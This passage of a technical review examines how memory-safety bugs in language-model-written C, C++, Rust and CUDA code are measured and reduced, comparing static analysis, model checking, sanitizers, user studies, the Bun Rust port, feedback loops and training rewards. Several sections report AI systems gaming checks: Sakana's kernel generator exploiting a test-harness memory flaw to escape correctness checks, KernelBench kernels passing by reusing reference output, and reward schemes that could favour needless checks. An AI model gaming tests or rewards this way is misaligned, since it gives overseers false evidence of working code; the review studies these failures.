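Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) used only static analysis in *LLM-CSEC*. They wrote 84 prompts based on CWE entries for C and C++ and gave them to ten models, most of them small and all released by 2024. CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis engine, flagged between 5% and 35% of the files, depending on the model and the system prompt. CodeShield, a pattern-based scanner from Meta, flagged between 0% and 11% of the same files.

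The most common CodeQL finding was an unchecked return value, which is often harmless. The low rates are also hard to interpret, because CodeQL can analyse only C and C++ files that compile, while the percentages include files that don't. Llama 2 had the lowest rate and was also among the models with the most files that failed to compile.

The third tool, Snyk Code, has no usable rate. The last row of its table lists 28 vulnerable files for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the tool found no weakness in that model's code. The whole row matches CodeQL's results, so it is almost certainly a copying error.

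### What "Broken by Default" proved

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, report that 55.8% of 3,500 code samples from seven models contain a vulnerability. They call the work a formal verification study because it uses Z3, an SMT solver, but the 55.8% also includes samples that only matched a suspicious pattern. Z3 produced a solution for 1,055 findings, which come from at most 30% of the samples.

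The figure is also an average over five kinds of task, and three of them have little to do with memory safety:

| Kind of task | Samples flagged |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Input handling, such as database queries and file paths | 56% |
| Passwords and login | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

Blain and Noiseux's tool, COBALT, works quite differently from ESBMC. It first searches the code for patterns such as this one, without an overflow check:

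```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

It then uses Z3 to check whether a 32-bit number `n` exists for which n × 4, truncated to 32 bits, is smaller than n. One such number is 2³⁰ + 1. Four times that number is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4, so the program would receive four bytes for over a billion integers.

Z3's arithmetic is right, but it applies to any 32-bit multiplication by four. On a 64-bit system, `sizeof` gives a 64-bit value, so the product is 4,294,967,300 and `malloc` receives the correct size. The overflow needs a 32-bit system or a program that stores the product in a 32-bit variable. ESBMC translates the whole program, including any earlier limit on `n`, but COBALT's encoding leaves `n` unconstrained. COBALT therefore relies on its pattern search, not its proof, to establish that the program can reach the faulty value.

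Blain and Noiseux selected seven of the 1,055 findings, built small test programs around them and report that six were confirmed "with runtime crashes under GCC AddressSanitizer". Their results table supports only four of those under ASan: two heap buffer overflows, an out-of-bounds read and a request for more memory than ASan allows, which is not itself a memory-safety error. The other two were a cracked password hash and an SQL injection, which ASan can't detect. Seven hand-picked cases also can't show what share of all the findings would cause an error at run time.

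In an earlier set of 250 samples, six other static tools together detected two of 90 findings with a Z3 solution, and CodeQL detected none. Blain and Noiseux see this as a structural weakness of those tools. It is at least as likely that a tool analysing code for a 64-bit system gives no warning because the multiplication doesn't overflow there. Of the 90 samples, 22 were in Python, whose ordinary integers cannot overflow, so it is unclear what Z3 proved about them.

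### Four tools on the same programs

Mahmud and colleagues ran ESBMC and two static tools, cppcheck and clang-tidy, on the contest programs they had tested with sanitizers. They set ESBMC to unroll each loop ten times and stop after 60 seconds.

At first, ESBMC could not parse 90% of the human programs, mainly because contest programmers often include `bits/stdc++.h`, a GCC header that brings in the whole standard library. After three small source edits that didn't change the programs' behaviour, ESBMC reached a verdict on 59% of the human programs and between 33% and 39% of each model's. Among the programs it decided, it found a violation in 60.1% of the human programs and 56.9% of the models'.

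The odds ratios in this table compare programs written by the models with programs written by people. A value above 1 means the tool was more likely to flag the models' programs.

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers, adjusted for test pass rate | 2.15 | 1.52 to 3.03 |
| ESBMC, programs with a verdict | 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| cppcheck, adjusted for program length | 0.68 | 0.57 to 0.81 |

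The cppcheck result is weak evidence about memory safety because most of the warnings concern code quality, such as a value that is stored but never used, and longer programs get more of them. Without the adjustment for length, cppcheck flagged 45% of human programs and between 34% and 46% of AI-generated programs, depending on the model. The ESBMC result is also weak evidence, because the programs ESBMC could decide are a different portion of each group.

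The comparison of individual programs is more revealing. It covers the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test.

| | ESBMC violation | No ESBMC violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer report | 120 | 537 | 657 |
| No sanitizer report | 1,160 | 3,145 | 4,305 |
| Total | 1,280 | 3,682 | 4,962 |

Mahmud and colleagues measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of programs that both methods flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged. Here that is 120 ÷ 1,817, or 0.07.

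The two methods shared 120 programs, but they would have shared about 170 if they had picked programs independently of each other. Part of the shortfall comes from programs that ESBMC couldn't decide. Even among the programs it did decide, ESBMC found a violation in 55% of those with a sanitizer report (120 of 219) and 60% of those without one (1,160 of 1,943). Its verdict therefore wouldn't have helped anyone guess which programs had failed under sanitizers.

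### An overflow that no test triggers

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two programs from Gemma. One solves a problem called "Bear and Raspberry" and begins like this:

```cpp
int n, c;
cin >> n >> c;
vector<int> x(n);
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i) cin >> x[i];
for (int d = 0; d < n - 1; ++d) {
```

ESBMC reports that `n - 1` overflows when `n` is INT_MIN, the smallest signed 32-bit integer (−2,147,483,648). The problem rules out that value, so no test contains it and the sanitizers had nothing to report. Mahmud and colleagues present this as a bug that only formal verification catches.

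The third line creates a vector with `n` elements, and C++ converts a negative `n` to an enormous unsigned size. The standard library then throws an exception, which ends the program before it reaches `n - 1`. ESBMC uses its own simplified models of the standard library, and its model of `vector` apparently lacks this size check. The code does fail to validate `n`, but the reported overflow can't happen in an ordinary build.

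Integer overflow accounts for 1,261 of the 2,058 violations that ESBMC reported on the whole benchmark. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that many of the counterexamples use inputs that the problems exclude. It is unknown how many of the violations could not occur even with those inputs.

### A counter beyond the checker's bound

The other program has the 32-bit step counter whose overflow UBSan caught on three of eight tests. ESBMC reported success because it examined only ten passes through the loop, and the counter overflows only after 2³¹ passes.

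With a setting called unwinding assertions, a bounded model checker checks whether each loop has finished after the last unrolled copy of its body and reports a failure if not. Mahmud and colleagues had switched the setting off, so success meant only that the first ten passes through each loop were safe. In all, ESBMC reported success on 99 programs that had triggered a sanitizer.

Raising the bound does little to help. No solver could handle two billion copies of a loop body, and even modest increases take much more computation. Before the edits to the source code, a bound of 20 with twice the time limit found violations in 832 programs, compared with 1,103 at the original settings. The 60-second limit also makes results vary between runs, because whether ESBMC finishes in time depends on how busy the machine is. Two runs with identical settings disagreed on more than 500 programs.

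### How rates of 60% and 2% can both be right

ESBMC flags a program if any possible input can trigger a bug, while a sanitizer flags it only if one of the supplied inputs does. Suppose 100 programs each read an integer `n` and compute `n - 1`, and every test uses a number from 1 to 100. ESBMC correctly flags 100% of the programs, because the subtraction has undefined behaviour when `n` is `INT_MIN`. The sanitizers correctly flag 0%, because no test uses that value.

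The real benchmark shows the same pattern. ESBMC found violations in 56.9% of the model-written programs it could decide, while sanitizers reported errors in 1.8% of the model-written programs that passed all their tests. The sanitizer rate is lower partly because it covers only programs that passed their tests, and because contest tests use only inputs within the problem's limits.

Running the code can also produce high bug rates if the inputs are hostile enough, as Chong and colleagues found when they fuzzed programs written by GPT-4o and by humans. The choice of inputs therefore explains much of the gap between the reported rates. False positives explain some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much.

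ESBMC also flags human-written code at high rates. Mahmud and colleagues' data suggest that it would flag ordinary human programs about as often as the AI-generated ones in FormAI and FormAI-v2. Those datasets contain no human programs for comparison, so their rates of 51% and 62% don't by themselves show that models write unusually dangerous code.

### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Suitable evidence |
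|---|---|
| Does code that passes its tests misuse memory on normal inputs? | Sanitizers, run on the passing programs |
| Can a hostile user break it? | Fuzzing with sanitizers, or model checking with untrusted inputs left free |
| Is it safe for every input the specification allows? | Model checking with those limits added as assumptions |
| Which lines should a reviewer look at first? | Static analysis |

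One objection to relying on sanitizers is that deployed software receives inputs its specification excludes. An image parser must survive a file with a stated width of −1, and an attacker can ignore a comment that says `n` is at most 100. Limits also change over time, as the midpoint bug in binary search shows. On this view, ESBMC's free inputs are more realistic than the contest tests.

The objection is right about code that reads untrusted data directly, such as a parser or a network service. For that code, a clean sanitizer run on the project's own tests is weak evidence of safety, and an attacker may send the same absurd input that appears in a counterexample. The objection is much less persuasive for a contest program, where the organisers guarantee the inputs, or for an internal function whose callers have already checked the values. Treating every such function as exposed would also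 count most human C code as vulnerable, which makes the vulnerability rate useless for comparing models with people.

Running each counterexample through an instrumented build would settle many of these cases. If the sanitizer reports an error and the specification allows the input, the program has an ordinary hidden bug. If the specification excludes the input, the program lacks input validation, which matters only where untrusted data can reach it. If the sanitizer reports nothing, the counterexample may be false, as the one for "Bear and Raspberry" seems to be, though sanitizers would also miss a few real errors.

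Blain and Noiseux tried a similar check on seven findings, but none of the larger datasets seems to have had one. Mahmud and colleagues also don't report how many of the 1,280 programs that ESBMC flagged had passed every test. That number, limited to inputs the problems allow, would show how many hidden defects the contest tests missed.

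## Evidence from programmers and software projects using AI

Programmers who work with a model can reject its suggestions, edit them or add mistakes, so tests of models working alone don't show how safe the finished code is. The main controlled experiment in C found little difference between students with and without a model's suggestions. It used a model from 2022, and the researchers looked for bugs by reading the code instead of running it under sanitizers. Accounts from two software projects describe how runtime checks caught or missed particular faults in newer model-written code, but they can't show how common such faults are.

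### A shopping list in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 computer science students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C. The program keeps its items in a linked list, where each item holds a pointer to the next. Students had to write 11 functions for tasks such as adding an item, removing duplicates and loading the list from a file. To make mistakes more likely, the researchers made the functions awkward, for instance by numbering items from one and returning results through pointers.

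Half of the students received suggestions from code-cushman-001, one of OpenAI's Codex models, in an editor that worked like GitHub Copilot. The other half used the same editor without suggestions. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, but only 58 of the 105 who signed up produced code to analyse, so the two groups may have been less alike than random assignment would normally make them.

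The students with suggestions wrote more code (281 lines on average, against 248), completed more of the functions and passed slightly more tests, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A third of all submissions did not compile as a whole, so the researchers tested each function separately, with correct versions of the others.

### How the researchers found the bugs

Three of the researchers spent 22 hours reading every submission together, without knowing which group it came from. They rejected static analysis because it gave too many false alarms and missed too many bugs. They rejected fuzzing because it is hard to tell which crashes share a cause, and a crash stops the program before it reaches later bugs. They describe ASan and UBSan as ways to find bugs, but in their account of the audit they mention only compiler messages, the tests and careful reading.

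Reading can find errors that ordinary tests never trigger. One of the 11 functions writes a description of an item into a buffer supplied by the caller, and one student submitted a suggestion for it that works roughly like this:

```c
sprintf(str, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea",
        item->quantity, item->item_name, item->price);
```

A constant at the top of the file limits the description to 100 bytes, but `sprintf` doesn't check the length. A test with an item called "milk" passes, and ASan would report nothing, because only a very long name makes the function write past the end of the buffer. The safe version calls `snprintf` with the limit.

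The researchers also counted every missing null-pointer check, the most common weakness, because the assignment didn't promise that arguments would be valid. Their counts therefore resemble those of a bounded model checker with unrestricted inputs, and aren't comparable to the share of programs that trigger a sanitizer.

### Bug rates with and without suggestions

The table covers functions that passed the basic tests. A bug counts as severe if its type is on a public list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. The last column comes from five programs that the model wrote alone.

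| | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing functions | 84 | 124 | 18 |
| Severe bugs | 180 | 278 | 43 |
| Severe bugs per function | 2.14 | 2.24 | 2.39 |

These published totals don't match the figures for individual functions in the same table, which add up to 196 bugs in 92 functions without suggestions (2.13 per function) and 262 bugs in 124 functions with them (2.11 per function). The two groups are close by either set of figures, and it is unclear which did better.

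Sandoval and colleagues based their main conclusion on bugs per line instead. The passing functions of students with suggestions had 22% fewer severe bugs per line on average. But a longer function with the same number of bugs has a lower rate per line, and the students with suggestions wrote more lines overall.

They then tested whether the rate of severe bugs could be more than 10% higher with suggestions than without. The p-value was 0.04 for functions that compiled and 0.06 for functions that passed the tests, so the second narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. They give no confidence intervals. Their claim that suggestions raise the rate by no more than 10% is reasonable for functions that compiled, but weaker for those that passed the tests, where a hidden bug is most likely to reach users. A study of 58 students on one assignment is too limited to support their broader claim that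 these models do "not introduce new security risks".

### Where the bugs came from

The researchers traced 564 bugs in the assisted students' code by comparing it with the suggestions each student had accepted.

| Origin | Share of lines | Share of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the student | 60% | 63% |
| Suggestion, unchanged | 16% | 16% |
| Suggestion, edited by the student | 18% | 20% |

Bugs were about as frequent in the model's lines as in the students' own. This comparison misses indirect influence, such as when a student rejects a suggestion and then types something similar.

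One potential use after free was more common in the assisted group. It concerns how a new item stores its name:

```c
new_item->item_name = item_name;           /* keeps the caller's pointer */
new_item->item_name = strdup(item_name);   /* makes a copy */
```

If the caller later frees the name, the first version leaves the list pointing to freed memory. A test that passes a fixed string such as `"milk"` never frees it, so both versions behave correctly, even under ASan.

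Of the 24 assisted students with this bug in their final code, 17 first encountered it in a suggestion and seven wrote it themselves. In most of those seven cases, the model then suggested the same mistake elsewhere. One student saw 20 faulty suggestions, accepted ten and handed in a program with five copies of the bug. Sun and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that coding agents copied unsafe patterns from nearby files.

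### Later user studies

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) asked 25 people, mostly graduate students, to solve two C problems, with an hour for each. Each person used Copilot, which was then based on Codex, for only one problem. Two reviewers checked the solutions by hand. CodeQL had detected none of the vulnerabilities in the trial samples, and the researchers thought fuzzing would be too much work because the problems relied on placeholder functions.

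Each solution received a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means it had none of the weaknesses the reviewers looked for. On the easier problem, the median was 82 with and without Copilot. On the harder one, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). Asare and colleagues suggest that Copilot may help more with difficult problems, but their data give little support for this. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine scored higher without it.

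The study is even less informative about memory errors. The reviewers found no double frees or uses of freed memory, and only four out-of-bounds accesses, three of them with Copilot.

There seems to be no controlled comparison of people writing C or C++ with and without a current model, and the Codex results are a poor guide to what one would find. More recent experiments mostly address other questions. *HiLDe* (2025) compared two AI assistants, using 18 people who knew both Python and C, and had no group working unaided. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compared 44 people's work with and without Copilot, but in Java, which prevents most memory errors. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) had participants repair vulnerable code and used hidden tests to detect repairs that only appeared to work.

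### GPU code that avoided its correctness check

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system in which language models write CUDA kernels, the functions that run on a graphics processor. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code, but outside testers could not confirm the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's admission that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the test program, so that some kernels escaped the correctness check.

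Here the functional test was unreliable, so passing it was no evidence that a kernel worked. NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer might not have exposed the problem, because a kernel can interfere with a test while using only memory it is allowed to use. Sakana did not say in its statement whether any memory access was invalid.

Later that year, the company's researchers published a stricter evaluation, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They found that their newer system made kernels 3.13 times as fast on average on KernelBench, a widely used set of GPU tasks, but 1.49 times as fast when they left out tasks with loopholes. Their own benchmark runs each kernel with several inputs and starting values. They also list two profilers and the static analyser clang-tidy, none of which checks memory accesses at run time.

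Lange and colleagues have language models read each kernel and predict whether it will work, to avoid testing bad kernels on expensive hardware. The model that looks for memory errors was right 80% of the time on 30 kernels, half of them correct. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 90%. That accuracy may be enough to decide which kernels to test first, but the model would miss too many errors to replace a runtime check.

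### Memory bugs in Bun before the Rust port

Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, had many memory bugs despite regular sanitizer testing. Its developers originally wrote most of it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the project ran its test suite under ASan on every commit and fuzzed its JavaScript functions continuously. Even so, the last Zig version fixed a long list of memory errors, including uses of freed memory, a double free and an out-of-bounds write.

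Many of the bugs occurred only after an unusual sequence of events. In one case, before copying data from a buffer, Bun converted an argument to a number. In JavaScript, this conversion can run the user's code, which could shrink the buffer before the copy began. Bun would then read past the buffer's new end. An ordinary test of copying would never shrink the buffer during the conversion, so it would not expose the bug even with ASan.

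Sumner doesn't say whether people or models wrote the faulty code, so these bugs are evidence about the limits of testing, not about AI. He concluded that the project needed a language that rules out such errors at compile time. Rust does this for most code, but in blocks marked `unsafe` the programmer is responsible for following certain memory rules.

### What checks found in the model-written port

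In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had an interest in the port's success. Other instances of the model reviewed every change. They saw only the new code and were told to assume it was wrong.

One fault they caught was in code for closing a pipe, a channel between two programs:

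```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
}
```

`pipe` owns a block of heap memory, which Rust frees automatically at the closing brace. But `close` only schedules the pipe to be closed a moment later by libuv, a C library. libuv would then use the freed block, and the function it calls afterwards would free it again. The Rust compiler accepted the code because it can't track a pointer that a C library has kept. An ASan build could have reported the error too, but only if a test had closed a pipe in this way.

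Sumner merged the port once the whole test suite passed on every platform. He gives figures for three systems, each with more than a million individual checks. Bun has since counted and fixed 19 regressions, which are faults that the port introduced. One of them led to a memory error that the Zig version already contained.

Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the model had set the block size to a temporary value of 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Exceeding the limit triggered an off-by-one error that the model had copied from the Zig code, and Bun tried to write just past the end of an array. Rust's bounds check stopped the program before the write. Bun's Zig releases for macOS and Linux had no such check, so the same error there could have silently overwritten other memory. The test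 suite had missed both the temporary value and the off-by-one error.

Outsiders soon found another problem using Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and looks for undefined behaviour. The *Miri* documentation lists out-of-bounds accesses, uses of freed memory and invalid uses of uninitialised data among the errors the tool detects. On 16 May, two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) described a bug report about a function that stores a file path without making sure that the memory holding it stays valid. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains that the test program created such a path, freed its memory and then read the path.

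The report proves that the function allows a use after free in code the Rust compiler accepts as safe, but not that Bun itself ever used the function this way. The proposed fix was to mark the function as `unsafe`, which makes callers responsible for keeping the memory valid.

Bun now runs Miri on a growing part of its code and continuously fuzzes all its parsers, which read formats such as CSS and YAML. By July, about 100 billion fuzzing runs had led to around 15 proposed fixes. Sumner doesn't say how many of these were for memory errors or how many of the bugs were already in the Zig version. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists 36 security fixes in the week of the merge, but also doesn't separate old bugs from new ones.

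We can't calculate a failure rate for model-written code from these numbers. To do that, a project would have to record who or what wrote every change and whether it passed or failed a sanitizer build. It would also need to compare the model-written changes with similar ones written by people, because maintainers may give models easier or more repetitive work.

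## Reducing the defects by prompting, sanitizer feedback and training

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to try to get safer C and C++ from a model, but there is little evidence that it helps. Running the code on hostile inputs and sending the failures back to the model has worked better, at least in small tasks. Published feedback and training methods use static analysis and model judgements more than sanitizers.

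### Adding clean examples to the prompt

Mahmud and colleagues repeated part of VulBench-CPP, their benchmark of contest programs, with two worked examples in every prompt. Both examples were human solutions that had passed all their tests and produced no sanitizer reports or cppcheck findings. The prompt still contained no security advice. The same three models each wrote one program for each of 100 randomly chosen problems, 61 of which had tests and were run under both prompts.

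| Programs that ran a test | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer report | 79 of 470 (16.8%) | 20 of 155 (12.9%) |
| Passed every test | 91 of 470 (19.4%) | 28 of 155 (18.1%) |

The odds ratio is 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.17, so the examples could have done anything from halving the odds of a report to raising them by 17%. Adjusting for the test pass rate moves the ratio to 0.85, closer to 1 (no effect).

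With only 20 flagged programs, the experiment could reliably detect only a reduction of about half or more. If the true rates were 16.8% and 12.9%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 1,300 independent programs per prompt. A modest benefit is still possible, but these results are not enough reason to rely on one.

The evidence for asking directly for safe code is no stronger. Jiang and colleagues told every model to ensure memory safety when rewriting PHP functions, and fuzzing still found hundreds of new bugs, although they did not test the models without the instruction for comparison. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found that instructions to write better code increased the number of maintainability issues on all four models tested. This is little evidence about memory errors, but it shows that asking for a quality may not produce it.

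### How a feedback loop works

A sanitizer-based loop has five steps:

1. The model writes a program.
2. A script builds it with ASan and UBSan.
3. The script runs the functional tests, and ideally a fuzzer.
4. If a test fails or a sanitizer reports an error, the script sends the model the code, the error type, the stack trace and the input.
5. The model revises the code, and the script returns to step 2 until nothing fails or the attempts run out.

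For `copy_name`, the model would receive a report of a one-byte write just past a 12-byte block, with a second stack trace pointing to the `malloc` call. These invented revisions all stop the report for "Hello, world":

| Revision | Copy of "Hello, world" | With a 100-character name |
|---|---|---|
| `malloc(strlen(s) + 1)`, then `strcpy` | Correct | Correct |
| `malloc(strlen(s))`, then `snprintf` limited to that size | "Hello, worl" | Last letter missing |
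| `malloc(64)`, then `strcpy` | Correct | Heap buffer overflow |

The `snprintf` version limits the length, but it drops the last letter to make room for the terminating zero. Any test that compares the strings would catch this, but a loop that checks only for sanitizer reports would not. The 64-byte version passes both checks until somebody supplies a longer name. A useful loop therefore has to rerun the functional tests and the input that caused the crash, and also try new inputs.

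Some CUDA tools already use sanitizer output in this way. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a tool that prompts a model to trace an error reported by NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer to a line of the kernel and suggest a repair, such as a bounds check or better synchronisation between threads.

### Feedback from attacks on the running code

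The most informative comparison of feedback comes from Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. Their tool, FALCON, has a language model write short scripts, called probes, that run the new code on hostile inputs. It then looks for a security violation in the record of each run, in three stages:

- A crash check looks for memory errors and sanitizer aborts.
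- A set of 21 fixed detectors looks for signs of other attacks, such as a hostile input reaching a database query.
- A language model judges any runs that are still unclear.

If FALCON finds a violation, it sends the coding model the probe, the record and the reason, and the model tries again. Before accepting a probe's evidence, FALCON checks that the code under test caused the violation, because a badly written probe in C could crash a correct function, for example by passing it an eight-byte buffer with a stated length of 100. Without this check, the loop might lead the model to add pointless defences.

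Le and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini up to five rounds on the 119 tasks of CWEval, a hand-written benchmark that tests function and security together. They hid the benchmark's own tests and compared FALCON with three other kinds of feedback. The "points" columns show the change over five rounds across all five languages. The C and C++ counts are calculated from the published percentages.

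| Feedback | Secure according to the feedback tool (points) | Functional and secure on hidden tests (points) | C and C++ tasks solved, first round | C and C++ tasks solved, fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 | 34 of 52 | 46 of 52 |
| CodeQL, static analysis | +5.0 | +6.7 | 34 of 52 | 35 of 52 |
| A model reading the source code | +16.0 | 0 | 34 of 52 | 30 of 52 |
| A model writing tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 | 33 of 52 | 37 of 52 |

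The model reading the source code reported steady progress when the hidden tests showed none. In a separate check on code with known results, GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when it judged a record of the run and 61% when it judged source code. A coding model given feedback that is wrong that often will regularly try to fix problems that don't exist.

FALCON's gain of 12 tasks in C and C++ is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the effect of sanitizer feedback. None of FALCON's 21 detectors covers memory errors, so it depends on a crash, a sanitizer abort or the final judge to reveal them. Le and colleagues don't name the sanitizers they used or say how many reports they produced. Most of CWEval's tasks concern weaknesses other than memory errors, so much of the gain may come from those tasks.

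The gains in C++ were also smaller on SecCodeBench-V2, whose tasks come mostly from real vulnerabilities and include some repairs as well as new code. GPT-5.4 mini's share of functional and secure C++ solutions rose only from 56.7% to 58.3%. The larger GPT-5.4 went from 56.7% to 65.0%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano from 41.7% to 55.0%. FALCON improved results across languages by differing amounts, though Le and colleagues describe the gains as consistent.

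FALCON also ran inside coding agents, but only on Python tasks, where it raised the share that passed the security tests by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points. When agents in SecRepoBench could revise their code, they gained more in correctness than in security, so a better security signal is worth having. But these repository results are far less impressive than the ones on small functions.

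### Feedback from CodeQL and the compiler

The repair loop in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) works on C code and uses no sanitizers. The model revises its code up to three times in response to GCC's error messages and CodeQL's warnings. The prompt also includes short advice drawn from earlier attempts at similar tasks. KLEE, a tool that explores program paths with a solver and produces inputs that trigger errors, runs once at the end, and its results aren't returned to the model for that program.

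They tested two small, old models on 5,000 general C tasks. The last column follows by subtraction.

| Model | Set-up | Did not compile | Flagged by CodeQL | Compiled without a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Without the loop | 42.4% | 34.6% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | With the loop | 21.8% | 15.2% | 63.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Without the loop | 45.6% | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| CodeLlama 7B | With the loop | 27.5% | 19.3% | 53.2% |

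CodeLlama's total CodeQL findings fell by 84%, from 15,088 to 2,463. For DeepSeek Coder, the paper understates the improvement. It reports that the share of compiled programs without a finding rose from 65.4% to 80.6%, but the first figure should be 39.9%, because the 65.4% includes programs that never compiled.

It is much less clear whether the code became safer. CodeQL guided the revisions, helped choose the best attempt and also measured the result. There were no functional tests, so a program that only returned zero would get a perfect score. The most common remaining finding was an unchecked return value from functions such as `scanf`, which may or may not lead to a memory error.

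Sriram and colleagues' CodeQL queries look for functions such as `strcpy`, and their prompts recommend bounded string operations. This choice of warnings could favour the wrong repair of `copy_name`, because the correct version above still calls `strcpy` and the version that loses a letter uses a bounded function.

KLEE could have provided independent evidence, but the paper doesn't report how many errors KLEE found. It reports only the percentage of programs KLEE could analyse. Those rates are within about 1.3 percentage points of the compilation rates, so they mostly show that more programs compiled.

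### More attempts or better feedback

A loop gives the model several chances, and some of its gain may come from that alone. In Sriram and colleagues' results, 22.9% of DeepSeek Coder's programs compiled without a finding on a single attempt. With four independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one such program would be:

1 − (1 − 0.229)⁴ ≈ 65%

The loop, with up to four attempts, reached 63.1%. For CodeLlama, the same calculation gives about 22%, well below the loop's 53.2%, so the feedback or the retrieved advice probably helped there. Plain repetition would do worse than these estimates, because they assume independent attempts and some tasks are harder than others. But Sriram and colleagues didn't compare the loop with plain repetition, or test it without its retrieved advice.

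Kadam compared many techniques with a baseline called best-of-n sampling, which generates several programs and keeps the one that scores best. With the same number of model calls, the baseline matched or beat prompting, self-revision and a reviewing agent in nearly every comparison on measures it didn't use for selection. A loop driven by static analysis beat it only on the analyser's own warnings. Of 66 published techniques, each tested on its main target, one beat the baseline by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce.

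These tests span several languages and didn't isolate sanitizer feedback, so they don't show that a sanitizer loop would fail. A stack trace contains information that another random attempt lacks. Le and colleagues gave all four kinds of feedback the same number of rounds, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain FALCON's lead, but they didn't compare FALCON with best-of-n sampling. A fair test would generate, say, five programs, run them all under sanitizers and keep one that passes, then compare it with a program revised four times.

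### Using security checks as a training reward

Reinforcement learning can train the model on the feedback. The model writes many programs, each program receives a score, and training makes high-scoring code more likely. The trained model then needs no checker when it writes code.

Most published rewards for secure code come from static analysis or another model. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) describes REAL, a method that averages a program-analysis score with a unit-test score. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses warnings from Bandit, a Python analyser.

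*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on C and C++, but its reward comes from a teacher model. The teacher marks the tokens (pieces of text) that make the code secure, and each adds a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, a penalty is spread over the whole program. In a correct `copy_name`, the teacher would ideally mark the `+ 1`. One risk is that a model could increase its reward by adding checks the code doesn't need.

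The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 20 of CWEval's 52 C and C++ tasks (38.5%) correctly and securely after training on examples and then with this reward, up from 15 (28.9%). Training on the examples alone gave 17, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave 14. Differences of a few tasks could easily be chance. The result is relevant here because CWEval's tests are independent of the teacher and use ASan for out-of-bounds accesses.

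FALCON's reward is closer to a sanitizer-based one, because a sanitizer abort counts as a violation. Le and colleagues leave out the language-model judge during training, so every security penalty rests on an observed event. The score for a program is:

reward = 0.5 × share of unit tests passed + 0.5 × security

The security score is 0 if a probe exposes a violation and 1 otherwise. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder were trained on 655 tasks and evaluated on 164 others with separate unit and security tests. SecCodePRM is a model trained to score code security.

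| Source of the security reward | Functional and secure, 3B model | Functional and secure, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

This is good evidence that rewards based on running the code transfer better to new tasks. It is not yet evidence about C or C++, because Le and colleagues don't break these results down by language or type of violation. It is also unknown how much the sanitizer aborts contributed.

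### Code that satisfies the checker

Code revised until the sanitizer reports stop may work only on the tested inputs, or may no longer do its job. For example, changing the overflowing 32-bit step counter in Gemma's contest program from `int` to `unsigned` would stop UBSan's reports, but large answers would still be wrong. The correct repair is a 64-bit counter.

Training can reward such behaviour if the score allows it. Under Le and colleagues' formula, a program that passes every unit test but overflows a buffer scores 0.5, the same as one that fails every test but triggers no violation. Their hidden tests show that the policies didn't end up producing useless code, but a stricter score could give no security credit until the program works. The evaluation in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) moves in this direction by discounting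 secure code that fails its unit tests.

Functional tests can be exploited too. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write CUDA kernels, describes a flaw in the KernelBench test program. The program ran the reference solution first, and the new kernel then reused the memory that held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest of the memory already held the correct values. Running the new kernel first fixed the flaw.

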